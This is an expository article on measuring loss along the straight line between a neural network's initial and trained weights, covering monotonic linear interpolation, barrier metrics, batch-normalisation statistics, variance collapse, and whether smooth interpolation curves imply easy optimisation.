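# Linear interpolation between initial and trained network weights as a probe of the loss landscape in early training

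## What does the straight line between two sets of weights show, and how is it measured?

Linear interpolation measures how a neural network's performance changes along the straight line from its initial weights, the numbers that define it before training, to its trained weights. A researcher calculates the weights at points along the line and tests the network at each one. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) introduced the technique in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* to look for obstacles that training might have had to overcome. Much of its appeal is that it needs only two saved copies of a network and no further training, and it remains in use. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) applies it to networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting labelled examples. Performance improved without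 interruption along the line in all 60 trials.

### Weights, loss and training

A neural network passes an input, such as an image, through layers of simple units to produce an output. Training adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that determine how strongly each unit responds to each of its inputs. Here "weights" also includes biases, the trainable constants added to a unit's output regardless of its input. Together, a network's weights make up one point θ in a space with one dimension per weight.

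The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on some set of examples, and the loss landscape is the loss as a function of θ. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The network derives these probabilities from its logits, the raw output scores, one for each class. The error is a cruder measure, the share of examples that the network puts in the wrong class. A network that guesses blindly among k equally common classes has an error of 1 − 1/k and a loss of about log k. With ten classes, these values are 0.9 and 2.30, and many of the curves in this field stay at them for much of their length.

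Training begins at random weights, the initialisation θ_0. At each iteration, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of examples, finds the direction in weight space that increases the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A checkpoint θ_t is a saved copy of the weights after t iterations, and θ_T is the copy saved at the end of training.

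Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, which are easy to classify. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 of them used for training. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The experiments also repeatedly use two families of network, VGG and ResNet. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers, most of them convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image. ResNets also have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Names such as VGG-16 and ResNet-20 include the number of layers.

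In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-16 with 14.7 million weights to 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-20 with 274,000 weights to 91.7%. Both runs took about 63,000 iterations with batches of 128 images, which is about 160 epochs of 391 iterations each.

### The line and its shapes

The points on the line are

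θ_α = (1 − α)θ_start + αθ_end, with α running from 0 to 1.

Each weight changes linearly with α, so at α = 0.25 it is a quarter of the way from its value in θ_start to its value in θ_end. The interpolation curve plots the loss, or the error, of the network θ_α against α. In the basic experiment, θ_start is the initialisation and θ_end is the trained network. A researcher can also start from a later checkpoint or join two networks from separate training runs.

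α is not time. SGD takes a winding route through weight space, and apart from its two ends it need not come near the line at all. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, grant that a one-dimensional slice discards information but credit it with "perfect fidelity": each point on the curve is the real loss of a real network, with none of the distortion that comes from squashing a high-dimensional path into a picture.

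Four shapes cover most of what people have seen:

- In a convex descent the loss falls steeply at first and then ever more gently, like the side of a bowl.
- A plateau is a long stretch on which loss or error hardly changes, usually at the level of random guessing.
- A late drop squeezes nearly all the improvement into the last part of the line. It normally comes after a plateau.
- A barrier is a stretch on which the loss rises.

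*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two networks along the line from initial to trained weights. The loss of a four-layer network on MNIST falls in a roughly convex curve, while the loss and error of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 stay high until close to the end of the line and then drop.

Both of those curves have the property that Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, call monotonic linear interpolation, or MLI. A network has it if the training loss at α₁ is at least as high as at α₂ whenever α₁ < α₂. A curve that stays flat for nine tenths of its length and then drops sharply meets this definition, as does a smooth convex descent. "Monotonic" and "convex" are easy to confuse in this literature, but the first of these curves is monotonic without being convex.

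### A network with two weights

The smallest example with most of these features has two weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it as a model of their larger networks. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so y = w₁w₂x, and its one task is to output 1 when x is 1. With squared error the loss is

L = (1 − w₁w₂)².

Start at (0.1, 0.1) and end at (1, 1), where the loss is zero. On the line between them both weights equal 0.1 + 0.9α:

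| α | w₁ = w₂ | output w₁w₂ | loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.980 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.303 | 0.487 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.601 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss falls all the way along the line, so MLI holds, but the curve isn't convex. It starts out shallow, steepens until α is about 0.53, then begins to level off. The slow start comes from the saddle point at the origin, (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent with small steps would keep the two weights equal, by symmetry, so in this one case training follows the line.

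The loss is zero wherever w₂ = 1/w₁, a hyperbola that contains the two trained networks (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). On the straight line between them, the output is 1 + 2.25α(1 − α), so the loss is 5.06α²(1 − α)². The loss is 0 at the ends, 0.178 a quarter of the way along, and 0.316 at the midpoint (1.25, 1.25), where the network outputs 1.56 when it should output 1. The loss stays at zero along the hyperbola, which connects the two networks through (1, 1).

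A straight line can therefore cross a barrier that a curve avoids, so a barrier on the line doesn't prove that the two ends lie in separate valleys. The networks (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both compute y = x and differ only in how they divide the scaling between two layers, yet averaging their weights gives a network with higher loss.

*SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) restates a result now several years old, that simple curves of nearly constant loss can join large networks trained independently. It explains that a straight line cannot do the same job because its two endpoints fix every point on it, while a curve has control points that can be trained to keep the loss low. When even the straight line between two trained networks has no appreciable loss barrier, the networks are said to have linear mode connectivity, which is rarer and more informative than being joined by a curve.

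### Taking the measurement

The procedure is short:

1. Save the weights at the chosen start, θ_0 or a checkpoint θ_t, and again at the end of training.
2. Choose a set of evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1.
3. For each α, compute every weight as (1 − α) times its starting value plus α times its final value, and load the results into a copy of the network.
4. If the network uses batch normalisation, discard its stored means and variances and compute new ones at these weights (more on this below).
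5. Switch off anything random, and compute the loss and the error over the whole of a fixed set of examples.
6. Plot both against α, and record the height of any barrier.
7. Repeat with several random seeds, since each seed gives a different initialisation and a different trained network.

Step 5 is included because noise can look like structure. Dropout, which silences random units during training, gives a slightly different loss at every evaluation, so Goodfellow and colleagues left it out of their finest-grained plots, where the scatter would have shown up as bumps. In Step 7, averaging curves over seeds can mislead, because the average may not resemble any single run. Vlaar and Frankle, for example, describe a ResNet-18 trained without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) in which some seeds gave a barrier and others did not.

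Studies differ in how many steps they take along the line. Lucas and colleagues used 50. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, used 100. Goodfellow and colleagues used 200 in their most detailed measurement, then added 200 more in the first hundredth of the line and another 200 in the last hundredth. The differences matter most near the end. Suppose the loss is proportional to θ² for a single weight, and that training starts at θ = 1 and slightly overshoots the minimum, finishing at θ = −0.01. The loss then reaches its minimum at α = 0.99 and rises again. In steps of 0.02, the last two readings are 0.000104 and 0.000100, so the loss appears to fall all the way to the end. Steps of 0.005 are small enough to show the rise.

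Lucas and colleagues analysed a many-dimensional version of this bowl with noisy gradients and found in simulation that about half of all lines should end in a small rise. A grid is more likely to miss this rise when the learning rate (the size of SGD's steps) is low, so a report that MLI holds means only that it holds at the resolution tested. A grid can also miss where the loss falls. With 100 points on the line, Frankle detected no fall in the test loss of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet before the final point, so the entire descent must have taken place in the last hundredth of the line.

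SGD works on the training loss, so claims about obstacles in its way should be checked on training data. Lucas and colleagues and Wang and colleagues plotted training data for this reason. Frankle plotted only test data, because evaluating the whole ImageNet training set at every point would have taken too much computation. The two kinds of curve mostly agree in shape but can differ near α = 1. Lucas and colleagues found that test loss rose there in MNIST classifiers while accuracy stayed the same, which they attributed to over-confidence. Over-confidence can have this effect because loss depends on how wrong a prediction is. If the probability given to the correct class of a misclassified image falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9, but the image still counts as one mistake. Such a rise is overfitting and should not be counted as an obstacle to training.

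The loss curve can also show a plateau where the error curve does not. Suppose a ten-class network always gives the correct class a logit 0.1 above each of the other nine. Its error is 0, but it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.109, so its loss is 2.21, slightly below the 2.30 it would get by giving every class equal probability. Explanations of the plateau have to account for both curves, and it is worth plotting both.

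### How high is a barrier?

Studies put a number on barriers in at least four ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

Lucas and colleagues call a path Δ-monotonic if L(θ_α₂) − L(θ_α₁) < Δ for every pair α₁ < α₂. The smallest Δ that satisfies this is the tallest climb anywhere on the line, measured from any low point to any later high one. Frankle instead takes the maximum increase over the loss at the starting checkpoint. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, follow earlier work in comparing the curve with its chord, the straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses:

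B = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − ((1 − α)L(θ_start) + αL(θ_end)) ].

Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two endpoint errors from the highest error on the line. They sample 30 points along the line and treat a difference under 2% as no barrier, to allow for noise. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses the same method with loss instead of error, on checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart during language model pre-training.

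The table applies all four to each of five invented curves, which are defined by their loss at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Every column uses loss so that the columns can be compared.

| Curve | Losses | Smallest Δ | Rise above start | Excess over chord | Excess over mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex descent | 2.3, 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Plateau, late drop | 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.1 |
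| Dip, then bump | 2.3, 1.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Early barrier | 2.3, 2.8, 2.0, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| Two trained networks | 0.1, 1.2, 2.3, 1.2, 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The choice of measure makes no difference between two trained networks of equal loss, but it matters a great deal on a line from initialisation. There, the excess over the chord gives a barrier of 1.65 on a plateau where the loss never rises. The excess over the mean gives 1.1 for each of the first three curves, because the highest point on each is the start. Both measures suit lines between solutions, which is what their users intended them for. The rise above the start misses any climb that begins after the loss has dropped. Of the four measures, only the smallest Δ catches every rise and nothing else. It matches the yes-or-no rule of Vlaar and Frankle, who count any stretch of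 increasing loss as a barrier. It has no built-in tolerance, so a reader needs to know how large Δ is, not only that it exceeds zero.

### Batch normalisation

Most VGG and ResNet experiments involve a kind of layer that has to be handled separately. Batch normalisation takes each channel (the output of one filter) and rescales it:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are trainable. During training the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both for use at test time, when there may be no batch to measure. After each batch it replaces the stored mean with (1 − m) times its old value plus m times the batch mean, and it updates the stored variance the same way. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a paper on network-intrusion detectors, gives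 the usual default, m = 0.1. At this setting an old value's influence falls below 1% within 50 batches, so the stored averages reflect only the network's very recent state.

At an interpolated point they describe nothing. No data has ever passed through the network θ_α, and the stored statistics at the two ends belong to two other networks. Interpolating them along with the weights looks natural but gives the wrong answer, for a reason that Jordan and colleagues set out. In the first layer a channel's value before normalisation is linear in the weights, so in the interpolated network it equals (1 − α)X₁ + αX₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the values of the same channel in the two endpoint networks. Means interpolate correctly under this rule. Variances do not:

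Var(X_α) = (1 − α)²Var(X₁) + α²Var(X₂) + 2α(1 − α)Cov(X₁, X₂).

If the two channels have the same variance and correlation ρ, the variance at the midpoint is (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance at the ends. Jordan and colleagues typically found ρ of about 0.4 between matched channels of separately trained networks, so the midpoint variance is about 70% of the endpoint variance. The interpolated statistic would still equal the full endpoint variance. The layer therefore divides by too large a number and outputs a signal that is too weak, and the same error in the next layer weakens it further.

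The remedy is to recompute the statistics by passing training data through the network θ_α, with its weights fixed, and recording the mean and variance at each normalisation layer. This requires no labels. *Input-Layer Starvation* averages over 200 batches of 4,096 records. Lucas and colleagues reset the statistics and ran one full epoch of training data for every point on the line, which adds 50 epochs' worth of data to each curve. They interpolated γ and β like any other weights. Jordan and colleagues found about 5,000 examples sufficient for their own correction, so a full epoch may be more than necessary. Recomputing also makes the curve a slice through the landscape that SGD moved on, because SGD used fresh batch statistics at every training step.

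Failing to recompute the batch normalisation statistics at interpolated points can greatly lower the measured accuracy. The clearest figures come from lines between two separately trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet. With the old statistics, accuracy at the midpoint was below 1%. Correcting the outputs of the convolutional layers raised it to 53.2% without changing the weights. In a network with batch normalisation after every convolutional layer, this correction is mathematically the same as recomputing the statistics. A reader of the uncorrected curve would have wrongly concluded that there was no usable network between the two.

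These numbers do not carry over to the line between a trained network and its own initialisation, where the two ends of a channel may differ in scale as well as direction. But a stored variance that is too large should still make the signal fade, so that the outputs hardly depend on the input and the curve gains a plateau at chance level. If the variance is too small, the signal swells and the loss can rise sharply above chance, creating a false barrier. Frankle does not mention recomputing the statistics in his description of the method, which might cast doubt on the long plateaus in those curves. However, Vlaar and Frankle note that Lucas and colleagues, who did recompute them, confirmed the plateaus independently, so stale statistics can't be the whole explanation.

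### Variance collapse

The fading signal is called variance collapse, and it isn't limited to batch normalisation. Jordan and colleagues measured it in networks halfway between two trained ones. The order of units within a layer doesn't affect what a network computes, so two networks may have similar units in different places. Before averaging the two networks, they therefore reordered one network's units to match the other's. Then, for each layer of the averaged network, they summed the variance of all its units over a batch of training data and divided by the average of the same sum in the two original networks.

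The ratio fell with depth. It was almost zero by the last layer of a 35-layer fully connected network, and it fell by more than a factor of ten in a VGG on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A network whose last layers barely vary cannot distinguish between inputs. The formula above is exact only for the first layer, and Jordan and colleagues offer the compounding across layers as intuition, but it gives the right order of magnitude. Ten layers that each kept 70% of the variance would leave about 3%.

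The correction, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each selected channel so that its mean and standard deviation match values interpolated between those of the two original networks. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy at the midpoint between two ResNet-18s from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. For two ResNet-20s, it raised midpoint accuracy from 34.7% to 92.0%. ResNet-20s with layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input and stores none, reached 88.4% at the midpoint without correction.

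That last comparison helped explain why two earlier results disagreed. Singh and Jaggi reported in 2020 that even a sophisticated alignment method left a barrier of 16 percentage points of error between ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported in 2022 that simple alignment left almost no barrier between wide ResNets. Jordan and colleagues traced much of the difference to Ainsworth and colleagues' use of layer normalisation in place of batch normalisation.

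Later work has confirmed the effect and shown that the explanation is more complicated. Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, split the signal at each layer into a part that depends on the input and an offset that depends only on the weights. In an eight-layer linear network made by averaging two networks trained on MNIST, the input-dependent part shrank towards zero with depth, while the offset, which comes from the biases, grew until it dominated the output. When they recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics of an averaged VGG-16, the stored standard deviations fell sharply and the stored means hardly changed, as expected from the first-layer arithmetic. Residual connections reduced the problem in their linear networks because they carry early signals past the layers that would weaken them.

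On the same account, REPAIR is flawed because the shift it adds back is itself an offset that doesn't depend on the input. Qu and Horvath tested this on two VGG-16s without batch normalisation, each about 92% accurate on CIFAR-10. Averaging their weights directly gave 10% accuracy, which is chance. Aligning the networks first raised this to 46.5%, but alignment followed by REPAIR gave only 39.1%. Rescaling without the shift gave 84.7%. For networks with residual connections, and for ImageNet, REPAIR was still the most effective of the methods they compared.

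Most of this research is now applied to model merging, which combines several trained networks into one by averaging their weights. *Model Merging* (2026) finds that averaging many networks damages activation statistics in the same way as averaging two, and that REPAIR brings the same benefit. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) adapts the correction to networks trained for different tasks by matching the merged network's statistics to those of the network trained for the current task. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), which generates network weights instead of training them, routinely recomputes batch-normalisation statistics on the target data.

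Someone merging networks can use any correction that improves the result near the midpoint, but someone probing the landscape needs the loss at θ_α itself, which rules out some corrections. Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics is still legitimate, because they are measurements rather than weights. But a plain VGG has no normalisation layers to reset, as *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) points out, so applying REPAIR to it changes its weights and biases. Jordan and colleagues concede that their rescaling is not strict linear interpolation. In such a network, the fading signal is a real feature of the line, and the loss curve should include its effect.

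## What did the first experiments find, and does a smooth line mean that training is easy?

Goodfellow and colleagues devised the straight-line test in response to an old worry about local minima, points where every small change to the weights raises the loss, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Gradient descent stops if it reaches one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) recall in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that researchers once blamed local minima for the difficulty of training neural networks. This worry led researchers to try remedies such as unsupervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data so that its main training run starts from better weights.

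By 2014 the fear of poor local minima looked dated. Plain SGD was driving training error close to zero on complex tasks, and two groups of theorists, led by Dauphin and Choromanska, had argued that most local minima would be hardly worse than the best one. But it was difficult to check what kind of landscape SGD was passing through. A learning curve, which plots loss against training time, is ambiguous. If it goes up and down, the landscape may be bumpy, or SGD may be changing direction because its batches are noisy. If it stays level, the weights may be on flat ground, circling a local minimum, or moving around a large obstacle. Measuring the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones gave researchers another way to examine the landscape.

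### Seven models

Goodfellow and colleagues tested seven models that performed well on competitive benchmarks. The models included fully connected networks for MNIST, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a generative model, a recurrent network for text, and a deep linear model simple enough to analyse with algebra.

Their best MNIST network used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. Its training included adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool the network), and it averaged 78.2 mistakes on 10,000 test images. An earlier version without adversarial training made 94. For both versions, the loss flattened briefly near α = 0 and then fell in a nearly convex curve to a broad, flat floor. Most of the learning happened in the first few epochs, and SGD stayed on that floor for the rest of training.

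Maxout could have been an unusually easy case, because its units don't saturate. A unit saturates when changing its weights no longer changes its output, which leaves SGD without a gradient to follow. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends. They found no obstacle on either curve.

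Their finest grids covered the two ends of the line. Near the start, almost interchangeable units take on different roles (symmetry breaking). Near the end, the network's features are almost complete. At a spacing of about 0.00005 in α, they found no small bumps in either place. They ran these checks on a ReLU network for MNIST, so the result doesn't rule out fine structure in the other models.

The recurrent network, an LSTM that learned to predict text from the Penn Treebank, also gave a clean curve. Two models did not:

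- The convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 had a barrier close to its initialisation, fairly wide but low enough to be invisible in a plot of the whole line. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the initial weights might have been too large.
- The MP-DBM, a generative model that can also classify digits, had a second local minimum on the line, with high loss. It started from very large, sparse weights, which may have sent the line through regions where its sigmoid units saturate. SGD itself passed far from this minimum.

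The paper's abstract states that the networks "never encounter any significant obstacles", which leaves room for minor ones. An appendix claims a smooth, monotonic decrease for all seven models, but the paper's own plots contradict this. The first exceptions to monotonic linear interpolation (MLI) therefore appeared in the paper that introduced the technique. One of them was on CIFAR-10, although Frankle described the original experiments in 2020 as work on MNIST.

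Goodfellow and colleagues also found a barrier on the line between two separately trained networks, as in the two-weight example. They found no minimum on the line between a random point and a trained network except the trained network itself. They took this as a sign that local minima are rare, although one line is a very small sample of a space with so many dimensions.

### What happens off the line

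Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how far SGD strays from the line. They split its position into a distance along the line and a distance away from it. For one maxout network on MNIST, they reported that the line captures at least two thirds of the norm, or length, of the weight vector at every point in training. Presumably this means that the distance from the line never exceeds about a third of that length. This measure can make the deviation look small, because the length of the weight vector includes the initial weights. A third of it could be a large share of the distance that training covered.

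They then looked for obstacles between the line and SGD's path. For each point that SGD visited, they plotted the loss along a second line, from that point to the nearest point on the main line, and placed these slices side by side to form a surface. For the LSTM and most of the fully connected networks, the surface resembled that of a deep linear model. It curved downwards near the start and upwards near the solution, with no obstacles between SGD's path and the main line. For the maxout network with adversarial training, a low but very steep wall confined SGD to a narrow canyon and kept it from reaching the main line, even though the loss fell smoothly along that line.

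They never saw a local minimum or a saddle point slow SGD down, so they concluded that its main difficulties were more ordinary, such as noise in the gradient and poor conditioning. Poor conditioning means that the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. They added that they had examined only the total loss over all training examples, whereas SGD uses the loss on one batch at a time, which could have a more complicated structure.

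In these plots, SGD follows a single smooth arc from start to finish, but Goodfellow and colleagues showed with a control experiment that this smoothness is uninformative. They simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps, treated step 900 as the "solution", and plotted the walk's distance from the line against its distance along it. With enough dimensions, the random walk traced the same kind of arc.

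A random walk in many dimensions gives a semicircle when its distance from the straight line between its endpoints is plotted against its progress along that line. Suppose the walk takes T steps of length 1. When there are far more dimensions than steps, random directions are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the walk is √t from its start after t steps and √T away at the end. With the final distance as the unit of length and u = t/T, the walk has gone a distance u along the line and is √(u(1 − u)) away from it, which is the equation of a semicircle. Only the height of the arc carries information about training, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues reported a ratio of lengths and disregarded the shape.

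Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved a similar result for principal component analysis (PCA), which is often used to plot training trajectories. PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the k-th direction captures 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second, and the walk follows a smooth cosine curve along each direction.

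In the newer *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, the top two directions capture 95% of the variance of one training trajectory and 92% of another, and the loss looks convex in the plane they define. For a random walk, the top two directions would already capture 76%. This comparison is rough, because the random-walk formula assumes more dimensions than steps and these networks had only 480 weights, but it suggests that much of the apparent simplicity does not come from the loss.

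### "Relatively easy to optimize"

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from these experiments that SGD succeeds on a wide variety of tasks because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize". They granted that finding a good direction in a high-dimensional space is difficult, but thought it much less difficult than finding a way through a landscape full of obstacles. Given the right direction, a coarse line search, which tries several distances along it and keeps the best, could train the network well.

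They cautioned that they had studied only networks that perform very well, with settings that other researchers had mostly tuned already. SGD may never meet serious obstacles, or it may work only where there are none, and researchers throw away the settings on which it fails. Linear interpolation can't easily distinguish these explanations, because it needs a trained network as its endpoint.

Later theory gave some support to each. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) presents concrete datasets for which the loss has a strongly suboptimal local minimum. Kawaguchi (2016) proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that every local minimum of a deep network's loss is global, under an independence assumption taken from earlier work. But Kawaguchi warned in a piece for the Funai Foundation that having no poor local minima does not make training easy. Saddle points, plateaus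 and poor conditioning can stall training in ways that look just like being stuck in a local minimum.

Frankle objected on empirical grounds, thinking it unlikely that an optimiser could follow the line given the long plateaus on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On this view, the 2014 conclusion reflects MNIST, which may just be an easy task. The objection leaves open whether a smooth curve, where there is one, means that training is easy.

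### Two functions that break the link

Wang and colleagues attacked the inference directly by constructing two functions, one hard to minimise with a smooth line and one easy to minimise with a bump. The hard one is

f(x, z) = −T(x,x,x) + ‖x‖⁴ + z⁴.

Here x is a list of d numbers, z is a single number, and T is a d × d × d array of coefficients that defines the problem. T(x,x,x) is the sum of T_ijk x_i x_j x_k over every choice of i, j and k. To see where the difficulty lies, write x as a length s times a unit vector v that gives its direction:

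f = −s³T(v,v,v) + s⁴ + z⁴.

Among vectors v of a given length, f is lowest where T(v,v,v) is largest. Minimising f therefore also finds the direction that maximises T(v,v,v), a problem Hillar and Lim had already proved NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can minimise f in every case in time polynomial in d.

Call the largest value p. At the minimum z is 0, and setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = 3p/4. Now start at x = 0 and z = z₀, a choice that requires no knowledge of T. Along the line to the minimum, x grows in proportion to α and z shrinks in proportion to 1 − α, so the loss is

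−α³ps³ + α⁴s⁴ + (1 − α)⁴z₀⁴.

Wang and colleagues scaled T so that p is at most 1, and proved that this curve is convex and decreases throughout whenever |z₀| is greater than 3√2/4, or about 1.06. With p = 1 and z₀ = 1.2, the loss falls from 2.07 to −0.11. The z⁴ term, which is easy to minimise by moving z to zero, accounts for 95% of that fall. Finding the direction of x, the only hard part of the problem, accounts for the other 5%.

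The line looks easy only because whoever draws it already knows the solution. Gradient descent from the same start would not find it, because the gradient with respect to x is zero at x = 0. Only z would change, and the descent would end at the origin, where the loss is 0.

The example is weaker because its line ends at a point that gradient descent misses, whereas in the neural network experiments the line ends wherever SGD arrived. A defender of the original inference could reply that the test was only ever meant for networks that had trained successfully. But successful training would then be an assumption of the test, so it couldn't also be a finding. Another weakness is that NP-hardness describes the worst case. Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, cite a decades-old proof that training neural networks is NP-hard too, yet SGD routinely trains them.

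The easy function has two variables. With r as the distance from the origin and φ as the angle, it is

f = (1 − (sin φ)/3)(r⁴ − 2r²).

Its surface is a circular trough of radius 1 around a central hill. The floor of the trough slopes from −0.67 at (0, 1) down to −1.33 at (0, −1), which is the only minimum. From a start in the trough at (0.87, 0.5), gradient descent with small steps follows the trough round to the bottom. The straight line cuts across the side of the hill. The table gives the loss along both lines:

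| α | Hard function | Easy function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | −0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.51 |
| 0.75 | −0.07 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.11 | −1.33 |

For any start in the trough within 60 degrees of its highest point, the loss rises by at least 5/32, or about 0.16, at some point on the line between the initial and trained weights. Wang and colleagues also state that gradient descent with very small steps reaches the minimum from every start except the origin. In their proof, they overlook starts exactly on the upward axis, which lead to a saddle point at (0, 1), but a random start is almost never on that axis.

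A smooth line is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a function to be easy to minimise. Both functions are artificial, however, and a link between smoothness and ease of minimisation could still hold for the functions that neural networks produce.

### Restarting from the top of a barrier

Vlaar and Frankle tested the link on real networks. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, picked out the runs whose lines had a barrier, and started a new training run from the weights at the top of each barrier. The loss at these weights was higher than at a random initialisation. If a barrier marks a region where training is hard, training from these weights should go badly.

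Training from the top of the barrier was faster, reached a higher accuracy, and ended at a solution with no barrier on the line from the new starting point. Vlaar and Frankle also started runs from points on either side of the barrier, five steps away on a grid of 50:

| Starting weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 99.44% | 90.01% |
| Before the barrier | 99.80% | 91.05% |
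| Top of the barrier | 99.86% | 91.12% |
| After the barrier | 99.88% | 90.85% |

Results from the three starting points on the line differ by about as much as results from different seeds, so starting at the top of the barrier has no special advantage. More likely, the second run benefits from the first because all three points already contain a share of the trained weights. Restarting from the line is also not an efficient way to improve accuracy, since it requires a complete training run beforehand, and the same network reaches 92.2% from a random start with ordinary weight decay.

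The experiment is still strong evidence that a barrier need not obstruct training. A barrier is a rise in the loss along one direction. A network at the top of it can move in millions of other directions, and SGD easily found a path to lower loss.

### What "easy" could mean

Vlaar and Frankle point out that the definition of "easy to optimize" is an open question. A complexity theorist might ask whether some algorithm solves every instance quickly. Someone training a network is more likely to ask whether SGD reliably reaches a low loss from random weights, how many steps it needs, or how well the trained network handles new data. The answers can conflict. For example, using less training data makes a low training loss easier to reach but usually lowers test accuracy.

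A more direct way to test whether training is reliable is to train many times and see whether any run gets stuck. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* does this for the simple equation whose 60 lines were all monotonic, with ten runs for each combination of two loss functions, two network sizes and two optimisers. No run ended in a bad local minimum. On a harder problem, the twisting of an elastic disc, 18 of the 20 lines fell steadily, one had a flat stretch and one had a small barrier. The repeated runs are better evidence of reliability than the lines, because they start from random weights and don't use the solution.

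Gradient descent can be slow even when the loss falls smoothly along the straight line from the initial to the trained weights. For example, if the loss is ½(100a² + b²) and training starts from a = b = 1, the loss along the line to the minimum is 50.5(1 − α)², which is convex and falls steadily. But gradient descent needs a step size below 0.02, because with a larger one a would overshoot by more each time. At that limit b shrinks by only 2% per step, so it takes about 228 steps to reduce it a hundredfold. If the curvatures differed by a factor of a million instead of a hundred, it would take more than two million steps, and the loss along the line would look just as smooth. Goodfellow and colleagues named poor conditioning as one of the main remaining difficulties, but their test does not detect it in this example.

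### Knowing the direction

Gradient descent follows the straight line by itself in one setting. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) considers a single-layer linear model trained on squared error with isotropic inputs, which vary equally and independently in every direction. The loss is then a perfectly round bowl. The gradient always points directly away from the minimum, so gradient descent in very small steps moves straight towards it. Stretching the bowl, as in the example above, bends the path.

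Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured how far real networks are from this ideal. They trained each network once to find its final weights, then repeated the identical run and calculated, at every step, the cosine of the angle between SGD's downhill direction and the direction to those final weights. The cosine is 1 if SGD is moving straight towards the final weights and 0 if it is moving at right angles to that direction. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine was never negative and stayed mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02, equivalent to angles of 89.6 and 88.9 degrees. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it exceeded 0.0018 for most of training and was rarely negative.

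SGD therefore makes a little progress towards the final weights at almost every step. If a step has cosine c with the direction to the final weights and the best possible length, it multiplies the remaining distance by √(1 − c²). Halving the distance then takes about 3,500 steps at c = 0.02 and about 25,000 at c = 0.0075. These counts are optimistic, because calculating the best step length requires the final weights. If the direction were known, a line search along it would need only a few dozen evaluations of the loss.

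Guille-Escuret and colleagues see the consistently positive cosines as evidence that training "never take[s] a wrong turn", but they acknowledge a bias in the measurement. Every step helps to determine where the run ends, so even a random walk in many dimensions has a positive cosine with the direction to its own endpoint, of about 1/√n when n steps remain. This is 0.02 with 2,500 steps left and 0.0075 with about 18,000 left, so the values for ResNet-18 are not impressive in themselves. Their stability is better evidence, because a random walk's cosine climbs steadily as the end approaches, while the networks' cosines stayed roughly constant for most of training. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tried two artificial loss functions, one very noisy and one very bumpy, and both produced erratic and sometimes negative cosines.

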